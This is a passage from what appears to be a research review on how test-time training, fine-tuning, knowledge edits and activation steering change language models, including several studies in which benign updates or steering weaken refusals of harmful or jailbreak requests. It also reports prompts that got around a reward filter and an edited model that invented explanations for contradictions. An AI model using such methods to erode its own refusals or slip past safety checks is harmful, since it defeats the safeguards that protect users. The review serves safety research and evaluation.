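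Shorter runs look much safer. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) also trained ALFWorld agents on their own reasoning and actions, updating them every five steps. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 50.7% to 53.1%, while Gemma-3-12B's fell from 22.4% to 22.1%. In failed attempts, the text used for updates became repetitive early. They therefore gave less weight to tokens in sequences that had appeared in earlier updates, which raised the success rates to 55.7% for Qwen and 24.3% for Gemma.

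A similar weighting left 54% of the damage in the long book streams. Wang and colleagues' agents had much less time to go wrong, because each attempt lasted at most 50 steps and each task started with a new adapter. The agent in the other ALFWorld test kept its updates across 274 tasks.

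## Do safety behaviours survive inference-time updates?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. An update unrelated to safety can weaken these refusals. In most experiments so far, training on mathematics problems has left refusals almost unchanged, while training on ordinary instructions, such as a request to write an email, has often weakened them.

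Like the arithmetic in the earlier example, refusals depend on weights that the update can change, and nothing in the update's loss preserves them. They may also be easier to disturb than most abilities. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research that found safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and relies on a sparse set of weights. If so, a small change in how an answer begins could turn a refusal into compliance.

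### Training on the user's own request

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested a simple case in which a language model takes a few gradient steps on the user's prompt, answers it and then resets. The prompts were 50 harmful requests. The model trained with next-token loss on the prompt alone, so the training text contained no harmful answers. With adapters, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten samples rose from 4% to 17%, averaged over seven models.

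The 17% combines each model's worst result from four settings, which ranged from one gradient step to ten. The full results, in per cent, vary a lot:

| Model | No update | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
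| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4.0 | 12.9 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

An operator who used the same number of steps for every model would see an average of 13% at most. With 50 requests, each request is two percentage points, so the small changes in the two largest models mean little. But the rise for Qwen2.5 7B, from one request to 19, is much too large to dismiss. Size may not be what kept the larger models stable, because Antonelli and colleagues reused training settings from smaller models instead of retuning them. A repeat with 100 different requests gave similar results, with the average rising from 5% to 23%, again at each model's worst setting.

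Some updated models produced broken text, such as one phrase repeated many times or the request echoed back. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such outputs that a standard judge model had wrongly labelled harmful. Adding them to a test set of 300 human-labelled answers lowered the judge's accuracy from 91% to 78%. They then added a second check for whether a response is a real answer and counted broken responses as safe, which raised accuracy to 92.3%. The correction prevents false alarms, but a low score after ten steps could now come from a broken model rather than one that still refuses.

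Deliberately harmful update data does far more damage, with average rates above 90% on the same measure.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

If an operator keeps the updates, training on one user's harmless question could weaken the model's refusal of another user's harmful one. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* using TTRL, which rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. They trained five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on problems from the AMC mathematics competition, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past refusals.

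Training on mathematics alone did little to weaken refusals. Across five models and three sets of jailbreaks, the share of prompts that got a harmful answer never rose by more than two percentage points, and it fell in eight of the 15 comparisons. Refusals survived even though the training included no penalty for moving away from the original model.

Adding 50 harmless instructions to the mathematics problems changed the result. The table shows the percentage of prompts from one jailbreak set that got a harmful answer.

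| Model | Before | After mathematics | After mathematics and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 | 24 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 7 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–5 | 4 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Khattar and colleagues suggest that the training rewards models for following instructions, which makes them more likely to follow harmful ones too. This is plausible, but the link is indirect, because the vote rewards answers for agreeing with each other, not for following the instruction well.

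In a further experiment, the researchers put jailbreak prompts into the training stream. They conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. If the model refuses in most of its attempts, the majority answer is a refusal and the model learns to refuse more often. Qwen2.5 1.5B gave harmful answers to 36% of one jailbreak set before training and 2% afterwards. On another set, the rate rose from 82% to 94%.

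The evidence for amplified safety is much stronger than the evidence for amplified harm. Harmful answers became less common in 13 of the 15 comparisons and more common in one. The 0.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 74% of the prompts in one jailbreak set to answering none, which is the opposite of what amplification predicts.

This may be because TTRL counted votes using the last token of each response as the answer. Khattar and colleagues point out that refusals tend to end alike, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Suppose that 47 of 64 attempts comply, each with a different ending, and the other 17 are refusals that all end the same way. Refusal wins the vote and becomes more likely, so TTRL can amplify the most uniform kind of response even when it isn't the most common.

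Mixing jailbreaks into the stream also reduced the gains in mathematics, even though the researchers trained for longer so that the models saw as many problems as before. TTRL on mathematics alone raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy from 24.0% to 37.7%, but with jailbreaks mixed in, accuracy reached only 32% to 36%. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 22.0% to 31.5% without jailbreaks, but ended slightly below its starting accuracy with each of the three jailbreak sets. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell to zero with one of the sets.

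In the training logs, models reused the same phrases for unrelated problems. Llama 3.2 1B often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0". Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from a wider breakdown, since a model that gives stock replies to everything will also give fewer harmful answers.

In one small model, giving the reward only when the majority answer was a number prevented both the change in refusals and the loss of accuracy. Prompts designed to get around this filter succeeded.

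### Earlier evidence from harmless fine-tuning

Researchers had already seen harmless data weaken refusals in ordinary fine-tuning, which usually takes more steps than a test-time update but changes the weights in the same way. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, which is a concern for methods that learn from one input at a time. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also reports weaker refusals in two models after training on narrower material, including school mathematics and code.

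A short training run can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, which takes about 25 gradient steps. The harmful-answer rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU also fell from 69% to 55%, so the training damaged more than refusals. When they trained an adapter instead, the harmful-answer rate was only 2.4% after the same 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000. An adapter may therefore protect refusals from a few updates but not from a long series.

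Guo and colleagues also tested whether conflicting gradients explain the damage. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of openly harmful training data. After training on these examples, a model with extra refusal training gave harmful answers 54% of the time, compared with 83% for random examples. The selection helped in that test but left most of the problem. Gradients measured at the start predict the effect of a small step, but 25 steps that update every weight can move a model well beyond the range where that prediction holds.

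*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, each trained for 200 steps. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Of these, 81 were trained on everyday or coding instructions, and the other three were versions of OLMo 2 13B trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Otherwise, training on mathematics or medical exam questions changed refusal rates by only a few percentage points.

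This matches the contrast Khattar and colleagues found between mathematics and instructions, but it is not a reliable rule. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapters trained on GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B. Cao and colleagues, however, found that the same model answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests after the same kind of training. Differences in training settings may explain the conflict.

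Cao and colleagues then checked whether models with weakened refusals could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, it kept a median of 38% of its original separation in versions with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. The models with weakened refusals still registered the distinction, but their activations reflected it less strongly just before they answered. A probe can show that information is present but not whether the model uses it, so this does not establish what caused the weaker refusals.

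Guo and colleagues' repair experiments support the same interpretation. Ten examples of refusals were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples. In one model, starting each answer with "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing any weights. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the damaged one restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This last result does little to locate the fault, because those activations directly determine the next token and copying them would have nearly the same effect wherever the fault lay.

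*SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that most protective methods are built for a single round of fine-tuning, and that damage can build up as a model adapts to one subject after another. *RefusalGuard* constrains the update to preserve the activation patterns behind refusals. It preserved refusals better than ordinary adapters did, with competitive accuracy on GSM8K.

### Using updates to strengthen safety

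An operator can also update a model during use to make it safer. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens at the model's input. The weights stay the same. The model first drafts an answer, and OpenAI's moderation service scores it from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm. If the highest score is 0.1 or more, the method tries small random changes U to the embeddings X and estimates which direction lowers the score Φ:

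g = average of [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)]/μ · U

Here μ sets the size of the random changes. The method moves the embeddings a short way against g, generates a new answer and repeats the process up to ten times. It also limits how far the embeddings can turn from their original direction.

On 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, the moderation service flagged between 17 and 278 of the original answers, depending on the model. The method reduced this to zero for four of the five models, and from 278 to 59 for the smallest, Gemma 3 1B. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that this model's safety training may be too thin for the method to build on.

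Some answers could be harmful even though none were flagged, because the same moderation service guides the search and scores the result, and the method could have found wording that the service misses. On 210 harmless prompts written to look suspicious, average harm scores did not rise, but these scores do not measure whether the answers stayed useful. The search averaged roughly 8 to 29 seconds per prompt.

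Other safety methods can backfire. On HarmBench, a set of 400 direct harmful requests, the moderation service flagged 17 answers from an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. It flagged 22 with AdaSteer, which steers activations, and 25 with RESTA, which adds random noise to the embeddings. These differences are small, but they show that safety interventions also need testing for side effects. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate system to block clearly dangerous requests and add safety guidance to the prompt for the rest.

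### Honesty and other trained behaviour

Antonelli and colleagues also measured how often models refused harmless requests. After two adapter steps on the user's prompt, Llama 3 8B refused 10% of them, down from 30%, so it had become more compliant in general. Qwen2.5 7B instead refused more harmless requests after one step, up from 2.4% to 6.8%, although it also gave many more harmful answers.

Training on users' reactions changed another habit in Cursor's Composer, which learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. None of these results measures honesty. Llama 3.2 1B's stock answer of 0 was often false, but a model that can no longer solve a problem differs from one that knows the answer and misstates it. Neither Antonelli and colleagues nor Khattar and colleagues tested whether models misstate answers they know, so their findings on refusals cannot show whether honesty would survive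 the same updates.

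## What else changes when facts are edited or activations are steered?

Knowledge editing and activation steering have effects well beyond the single change researchers designed them to make. An edit gives a model a new answer about a particular fact, but long runs of edits have left models unable to answer unrelated questions. A steering direction might make a model's answers more concise, but steering one behaviour typically shifts more than 20 others.

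### Rewriting one fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second matrix of a feed-forward block as a memory. As Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, the block's first layer turns each token into a key k, and the second layer, a matrix W, turns that key into a value Wk. Suppose an operator wants the model to complete "The president of the United States is" with a new name. The procedure is as follows:

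1. Record the key k at the last token of the subject, here "States".
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model produce the new name.
3. Change W so that it returns v when it receives k.

Many matrices satisfy the third step. ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the values for a large sample of other keys. If C is the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ over that sample, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

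The added part is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it a rank-one matrix. For any other key k′, the output changes by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction on the right is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with it. The TTT layer had the same kind of spillover, but here it also depends, through C, on how common each direction is among the sampled keys. As a result, ROME protects common inputs better than rare ones. For example, suppose each key has two numbers, C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and k is (1, 1). The key (1, 0) then receives about 1% of the change and the key (0, 1) receives about 99%. Without C, each would receive 50%.

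Spillover is hardest to avoid when two prompts share a subject. Language models process text from left to right, so "The United States has a president called" and "The United States has a capital called" produce the same key at "States". If the president's name has been edited, the edited layer returns the new value for both prompts, and only later computation can keep that name out of the answer about the capital.

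A similar problem arises for single neurons. To stop a model reproducing memorised text, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) edit what selected neurons add to its activations (*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*). One neuron can contribute to several unrelated features, and the edit applies wherever the model uses that neuron.

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. It puts the new keys and values into matrices K and V, puts the sampled old keys into K₀, and looks for the change Δ that minimises

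λ₁‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term measures how far the matrix is from returning the new values, and the second measures how much the old values move. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, usually layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B. The first of these five supplies about a fifth of the required change, the next about a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest. Each matrix then changes less, but each later layer receives activations that the earlier edits have altered.

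### After a thousand edits

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on ordinary questions that language models had answered wrongly. On Llama 2 7B, single edits corrected 38.5% of the answers on average, compared with about 96% in earlier papers. Those papers fed the model the correct answer token by token during testing and cut off its output at the length of that answer, which hid a side effect. When edited models had to stop by themselves, they often gave the right answer and then kept going. One answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and went on repeating the name. Single edits otherwise did little damage to unrelated answers.

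The damage was much greater after 1,000 edits, applied one at a time. The table shows average results over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (two models for MEND). Reliability is the share of edited questions that the model answers correctly, and both columns are in per cent.

| Method | How it stores a new fact | Reliability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | Trains selected weights on the new answer | 40.5 | 9.3 |
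| WISE | Adds a separate memory | 10.9 | 9.7 |
| GRACE | Adds a separate module | 1.8 | 100.0 |
| ROME | Makes a rank-one change to one matrix | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| MEMIT | Changes several layers | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEND | Uses a second network to predict the weight change | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In Yang and colleagues' detailed results, the average reliability of every method except FT-M is about 3%. They report it as 9.3%, which is the average with FT-M included. Their average locality of 21.3% is also misleading, because it is raised by GRACE, which left unrelated answers unchanged but almost never produced the new answers. Without GRACE, average locality is about 4%.

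Editing facts one at a time is part of the problem. MEMIT did best when it edited all 1,000 facts in a single batch, although no method reached 30% reliability in the batch tests. In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit 100 facts in five batches of 20. The model learned most of the first batch, then lost much of it as MEMIT edited the later batches.

### Does the damage have to grow?

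Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that the damage follows from the way models represent information. A model's activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. In one late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction varied about 100 million times as much as the weakest. Let s be the normal amount of variation along a direction, and let c be the shift that an edit causes along it. The relative distortion is

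R = |c| / s

A shift of 0.01 is negligible for activations that normally vary by 10, but it is ten times the normal variation for those that vary by 0.001. If every edit pushes the activations the same way, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to the number of edits.

This linear growth is a worst case. If the edits pushed in unrelated directions, many of the shifts would cancel and the distortion would grow only with the square root of T. The derivation also assumes that the weak directions stay fixed, but Ren and colleagues measured rapid drift in them as edits accumulated, which they expect to worsen the distortion. A large relative change along a direction the model barely uses might also do no harm.

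Greater distortion was associated with lower reliability and locality for ROME and MEMIT, but AlphaEdit showed no clear relationship. The association is weak evidence that distortion causes the damage, because both tend to increase with the number of edits. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

In their experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, average accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 2.7 points after ten edits with ROME and was close to zero after 100. AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that a sample of existing keys doesn't use, caused almost no loss of reasoning. But the model's score on unrelated facts fell from an already low 15.5% to 8.0% over a sequence of edits.

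A system that looked up new facts and put them in the prompt did better than every method that changed weights. The model gave the new answer 90% of the time, and its score on unrelated facts stayed at 15.5%. However, the lookup makes the prompt longer and each answer slower.

Liu and colleagues found that much of the damage to general abilities comes from how sequential methods calculate their edits. The usual method protects the original keys each time but ignores the keys of earlier edits, so a new fact can overwrite an old one. Their alternative keeps two running totals:

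A = λ₂C + λ₁ Σ kᵢkᵢᵀ

B = λ₁ Σ (vᵢ − W₀kᵢ)kᵢᵀ

Here W₀ is the original matrix, and the sums run over all edits so far. After each edit, the new matrix is W₀ + BA⁻¹, which is exactly what MEMIT's objective would give for the same keys and values if all the facts had arrived in one batch.

Liu and colleagues also proved upper bounds on the size of the weights. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows logarithmically for methods that protect earlier keys, and stays constant for the batch-equivalent method. A bounded change in the weights can shift the layer's output only by a bounded amount, so linear growth is not inevitable. But the distortion may still be large, especially along weak directions.

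The table shows how the method performed on Qwen3-8B as Liu and colleagues added facts from CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false statements. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | 1,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to the edited question | 98.8 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| New answer to a paraphrase | 54.4 | 51.6 | 49.0 |
| Locality | 11.3 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
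| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Judging the sentiment of a sentence | 83.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 |

General abilities held up well, whereas ordinary MEMIT and AlphaEdit broke down within about 2,000 edits on Llama 3 8B. But locality on CounterFact was already only 11.3% after 1,000 edits, meaning the model had changed most of its answers to unrelated questions. These questions concern the same kinds of fact as the edits, so they are a harder test than judging the sentiment of a sentence. Locality was higher on ZsRE, another standard set of facts, at 37.2% after 10,000 edits.

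The 91.3% can't be compared with the reliability figures from *The Mirage of Model Editing*, because it measures whether the model ranks the new answer first rather than whether it writes a correct answer and stops. The exact match with batch editing holds only for a single layer, or for several layers with independent targets.

The choice of loss can improve locality considerably. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) trained one matrix of Llama 3 8B on 3,000 CounterFact facts. With an existing fine-tuning method, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, but locality was only 1.9%. The ordinary training loss falls as the new answer becomes more probable, regardless of how the probabilities of all the other words change.

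KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a set level, which is 85% in the main tests. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other words. Suppose the model gives "Paris" twice the probability of "Lyon" and the edit raises "Rome" to 85%. The penalty is then lowest when the remaining 15% is split into 10% for "Paris" and 5% for "Lyon". Another penalty applies to changes in how the model predicts the words of the question.

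With this loss, locality rose to 44.8%, so more than half of the unrelated answers still changed. The model still gave 99.7% of the new answers. Average performance on five general tests was 60.8%, compared with 62.1% before editing and 41.9% with the existing method. The penalties cover only the prompts used for editing, so the gain on unrelated questions is generalisation. Success on paraphrased questions fell from 55.8% to 47.4%, although it rose on Qwen2.5 7B.

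### Facts that should change but don't

If the United States gets a new president, it usually gets a new First Lady too. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects, and edits mostly fail to produce them. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen et al., 2025) edited facts in Llama 3 8B one at a time, testing and undoing each edit before the next. With MEMIT, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time but answered only 18.6% of the questions about logically implied facts correctly. With LoRA adapters, it answered 23.7% of those questions correctly. A likely reason is that the model stores the First Lady's name as a separate fact and retrieves it without first retrieving the president's name.

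Some of those failures may be caused by the test rather than the edit. If an edit changes which university someone graduated from, the answer to a question about where that person studied also depends on the university's location. Even before the edit, the model may have associated the university with a different location from the one in the database.

ChainEdit works out the implied facts before editing the model. It takes rules from a large database, such as the rule that the First Lady is the president's spouse, and prompts the model to fill in the names. It then edits the original and implied facts together. This raised MEMIT's score on implied facts to 58.7%, but success on the original facts fell to 90.0%. Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to facts that share a subject, because MEMIT then has to map one key to several values. A version of MEMIT that handles shared subjects restored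 success to 98.2%.

Logic doesn't always determine which fact should change. If an edit makes Alice and Carol sisters, they should have the same father, but the operator has to decide whether to change Alice's father or Carol's.

Ripple effects also mean that a more local edit isn't always better. An edit that changes only the president's name would do well on a locality test but leave the model contradicting itself. Ren and colleagues saw such contradictions in their reasoning model, which could produce the right next word after an edit and then return to the old fact as it reasoned. It sometimes invented an explanation to reconcile the two.

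### One direction, many behaviours

Steering adds a direction v to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

To find the steering vector v, operators usually average the activations for examples that show a behaviour, then subtract the average for examples that lack it. The coefficient α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value suppresses the behaviour.

This subtraction captures every consistent difference between the two groups. Concise answers, for instance, also tend to contain fewer explanations and fewer warnings, so a direction for conciseness may reduce all three. Directions also overlap because a layer with a few thousand numbers has to represent many more properties than that. If the model's activations along a direction r indicate some other property, steering changes that reading to

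r · h′ = r · h + α(r · v)

If both directions have length 1 and their overlap r · v is 0.2, steering at a strength of 10 moves the other property by 2. Later layers transform the change, so steering along a direction with no overlap at the chosen layer can still affect the other property.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how common such effects are. They defined 67 behaviours, from fixing code to disclosing uncertainty, and studied two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 steering directions reliably changed the intended behaviour. They applied each of these directions at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a separate language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

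Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, an average of about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. In the smallest model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

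A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation. In this pattern, steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or terser. Answer length alone accounted for at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern involves more than length.

For a given pair of behaviours, side effects often differ depending on which one the operator steers. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. A common safety check measures the angle between two steering directions, but this angle is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so the check cannot predict opposite effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement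 explained 23%.

Ong and colleagues built a better forecast from ordinary, unsteered text. They fitted a matrix P that predicts activations a few layers later from those at the steering layer, and a probe rⱼ that recognises behaviour j in the later activations. The forecast for steering behaviour i is

predicted effect on j = (P vᵢ) · rⱼ

For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the direction of change right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method is less useful for ranking side effects by size. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, whereas two halves of the measurements correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. Knowing which behaviours shift under almost any steering predicts the largest effects better than the method does.

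An operator could use the forecast to choose what to test first, but not to skip testing. The underlying scores also call for caution because human raters reproduced the ordering for only four of the 15 main behaviours they checked, although a second language model's scores closely matched the first's.

### How far steering can go

Stronger steering produces more of the intended behaviour and usually does more damage to other abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looked for the strongest useful setting that kept losses on three tests of knowledge and common sense within a fixed limit of one, three or five percentage points. The study covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, each steered up and down, for a total of 56 combinations. Raj chose each setting using one set of questions, then tested it on new ones without further adjustment.

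| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable setting at first | Settings that passed on new questions | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The intended change in behaviour carried over well to the new questions, and most failures came from lost capability. The results for the one-point limit probably exaggerate the damage, because a setting passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval stayed within the limit. With 1,172 to 1,500 questions per test, chance variation alone could push it outside.

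Other abilities declined even when the models stayed within the limit on those tests. At the three-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.24 points. The loss was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations because the mathematics test had just 64 questions. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Steering produced its intended effect less reliably when models wrote free answers than when they chose between two options. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, rose and fell as intended. But steering towards hallucination and away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4. Some steered answers from Llama 3.1 never ended.

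### Flat knowledge scores and weaker safety

Steering can also weaken a model's refusals while barely changing its knowledge scores. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models along directions for traits such as openness and short-term thinking, none of which explicitly concerned refusals. With simple jailbreak prompts, steering raised the rate at which the models answered harmful requests by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the direction. Without jailbreaks, the change was usually under 15 points.

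Scores on MMLU changed by at most 3.2 points in four of the six models, but by up to 8.5 points in Llama 2 7B and 12.3 points in Qwen2.5 7B. Some of the flat scores are weak evidence. Gemma 7B scored 22% with and without steering, below the 25% expected from guessing. On TriviaQA, a second knowledge test, each of the four Qwen models had the same score at every reported setting, to one decimal place. That would be surprising if steering had been active during the test. The larger Qwen models support the finding best because their MMLU scores changed, but only slightly.

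Li and colleagues trace the safety changes to overlap with a direction that controls refusal. In five of the six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the differences between steering directions under one kind of jailbreak. But when they removed the overlapping part from each steering direction, the safety changes shrank by only about 11% to 25% on average. Refusal may depend on several directions, or later layers may recreate the removed part.

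Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering direction's overlap with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. They used different models, a much wider range of behaviours, and prompts that were ordinary or borderline rather than openly harmful. A small overlap is therefore not enough to show that a steering direction is safe.

### Persistent edits and removable steering

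An edit stays in the weights until someone reverses it. Restoring a copy of the model saved before the edit also removes every later edit. The running totals that Liu and colleagues keep should let an operator remove a single fact by subtracting its terms from A and B and recalculating the matrix. Steering requires no such records, because the operator can switch it off.

The two methods also differ in which inputs they affect while active. A rank-one edit changes a layer's output in proportion to the overlap between the current key and the edited one, so some inputs are almost unaffected. Steering adds the same vector αv for every input. Ong and colleagues applied it at every token of the prompt and the answer, so a direction meant to shorten casual replies would also act on a medical question or a piece of code.

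The side effects of an edit can be harder to notice than those of steering. An edit about an obscure politician may cause errors only when someone asks about a similar person, which could be months later. A steering direction acts on every request, so its side effects are more likely to appear in an ordinary sample of answers, if someone measures the behaviour it has changed.

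## Can a small weight edit repair one fault and leave the rest alone?

Small weight edits have repaired several specific faults with few or no side effects. In most of these cases, the model already had the skill it needed, but one narrow part of the system prevented it from using that skill. The evidence comes mainly from weight-space programming, in which a language model (the editor) inspects a network's weights and writes new values directly, without gradient training. The editor usually has to work out what is wrong first, whereas in knowledge editing someone has already chosen the change.

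Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced the method in a blog post in November 2026. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) describes one of its demonstrations, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a network that had failed every attempt to control a simulated car. The repair changed 6,073 of the network's 171,664 weights. Editors typically get a Python workspace for calculations and a limited number of test runs, so most versions of the method need feedback about the model's behaviour, though they involve no training.

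### A robot that misread unusual wordings

In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026) tested the method on a fault that nobody had planted. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of π0.5, a 3.6-billion-parameter robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, the robot could turn on a stove when the instruction used familiar words. When told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate and ran out of time after 300 steps.

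The editor traced such failures to individual words. The controller has an embedding table with a row of 2,048 numbers for each of 257,152 tokens, and it looks up the rows for the tokens in each instruction. The rows for words such as "cooker" and "basin" led the robot to the wrong task. The editor moved these rows toward the rows of words from the robot's standard instructions:

E′ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)Eᵢ + αᵢ · (average of Eⱼ for j in Tᵢ)

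Here Eᵢ is the original row for word i, Tᵢ is the set of familiar words the row moves toward, and αᵢ sets how far it moves. With α at 1, "cooker" received the same row as "stove". "Activate" moved three-quarters of the way to "turn", and "dairy" moved halfway to the average of "cheese", "milk" and "butter". The largest edit changed 65 rows, which hold less than 0.004% of the controller's parameters. With that edit, the robot turned on the stove in 78 steps.

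Three separate editing sessions started from the same controller. Each could make up to 50 requests to the simulator, and a request could include many practice episodes. None had access to the 765 held-out instructions, on which the original controller succeeded 86.3% of the time.

| Session | Rows edited | Success on all 765 | Repairs / regressions | Instructions with an edited word | Success on those | Changes on the rest |
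|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 89.4% | 32 / 8 | 216 | 67.6% → 78.7% | 0 of 549 |
| B | 20 | 88.0% | 18 / 5 | 125 | 52.8% → 63.2% | 0 of 640 |
| C | 65 | 92.0% | 48 / 4 | 335 | 74.3% → 87.5% | 0 of 430 |

Averaging over all 765 instructions understates the regression rate, because most of them could not be affected. Among instructions that contained an edited word and had worked before, the edit from session C broke 1.6%, the edit from session A 5.5% and the edit from session B 7.6%. One of session C's four regressions was an instruction to put "the rounded container used for holding food" on "the upper storage unit". The edit had moved "rounded" toward "bowl" and "upper" toward "top". Both changes seem right for that task, so sensible target words do not rule out regressions.

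Most of session C's gain came from the 174 hardest instructions, which replace the names of objects and actions with descriptions. Success on these rose from 59.8% to 78.2%, while success on the other 591 rose from 94.1% to 96.1%.

The size of the gain also depends on the test. In an earlier sample of 200 held-out instructions, session C's edit raised the number of successes only from 181 to 185, which could be chance. Zhang and colleagues then tested the same edits on the full held-out set, using one random seed. Session B had checked its edit on practice instructions with five seeds. Successes rose from 451 to 465 out of 512 on one seed but fell from 332 to 330 out of 381 on another. The fall came from two repairs and four regressions, which are too few to establish harm, but the edit did not help equally on every seed.

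### Why the other 430 outcomes stayed the same

The controller never reads the edited rows when an instruction contains none of the edited words. Its next movements can be written as

action = F(V(o), E[I(c)], z)

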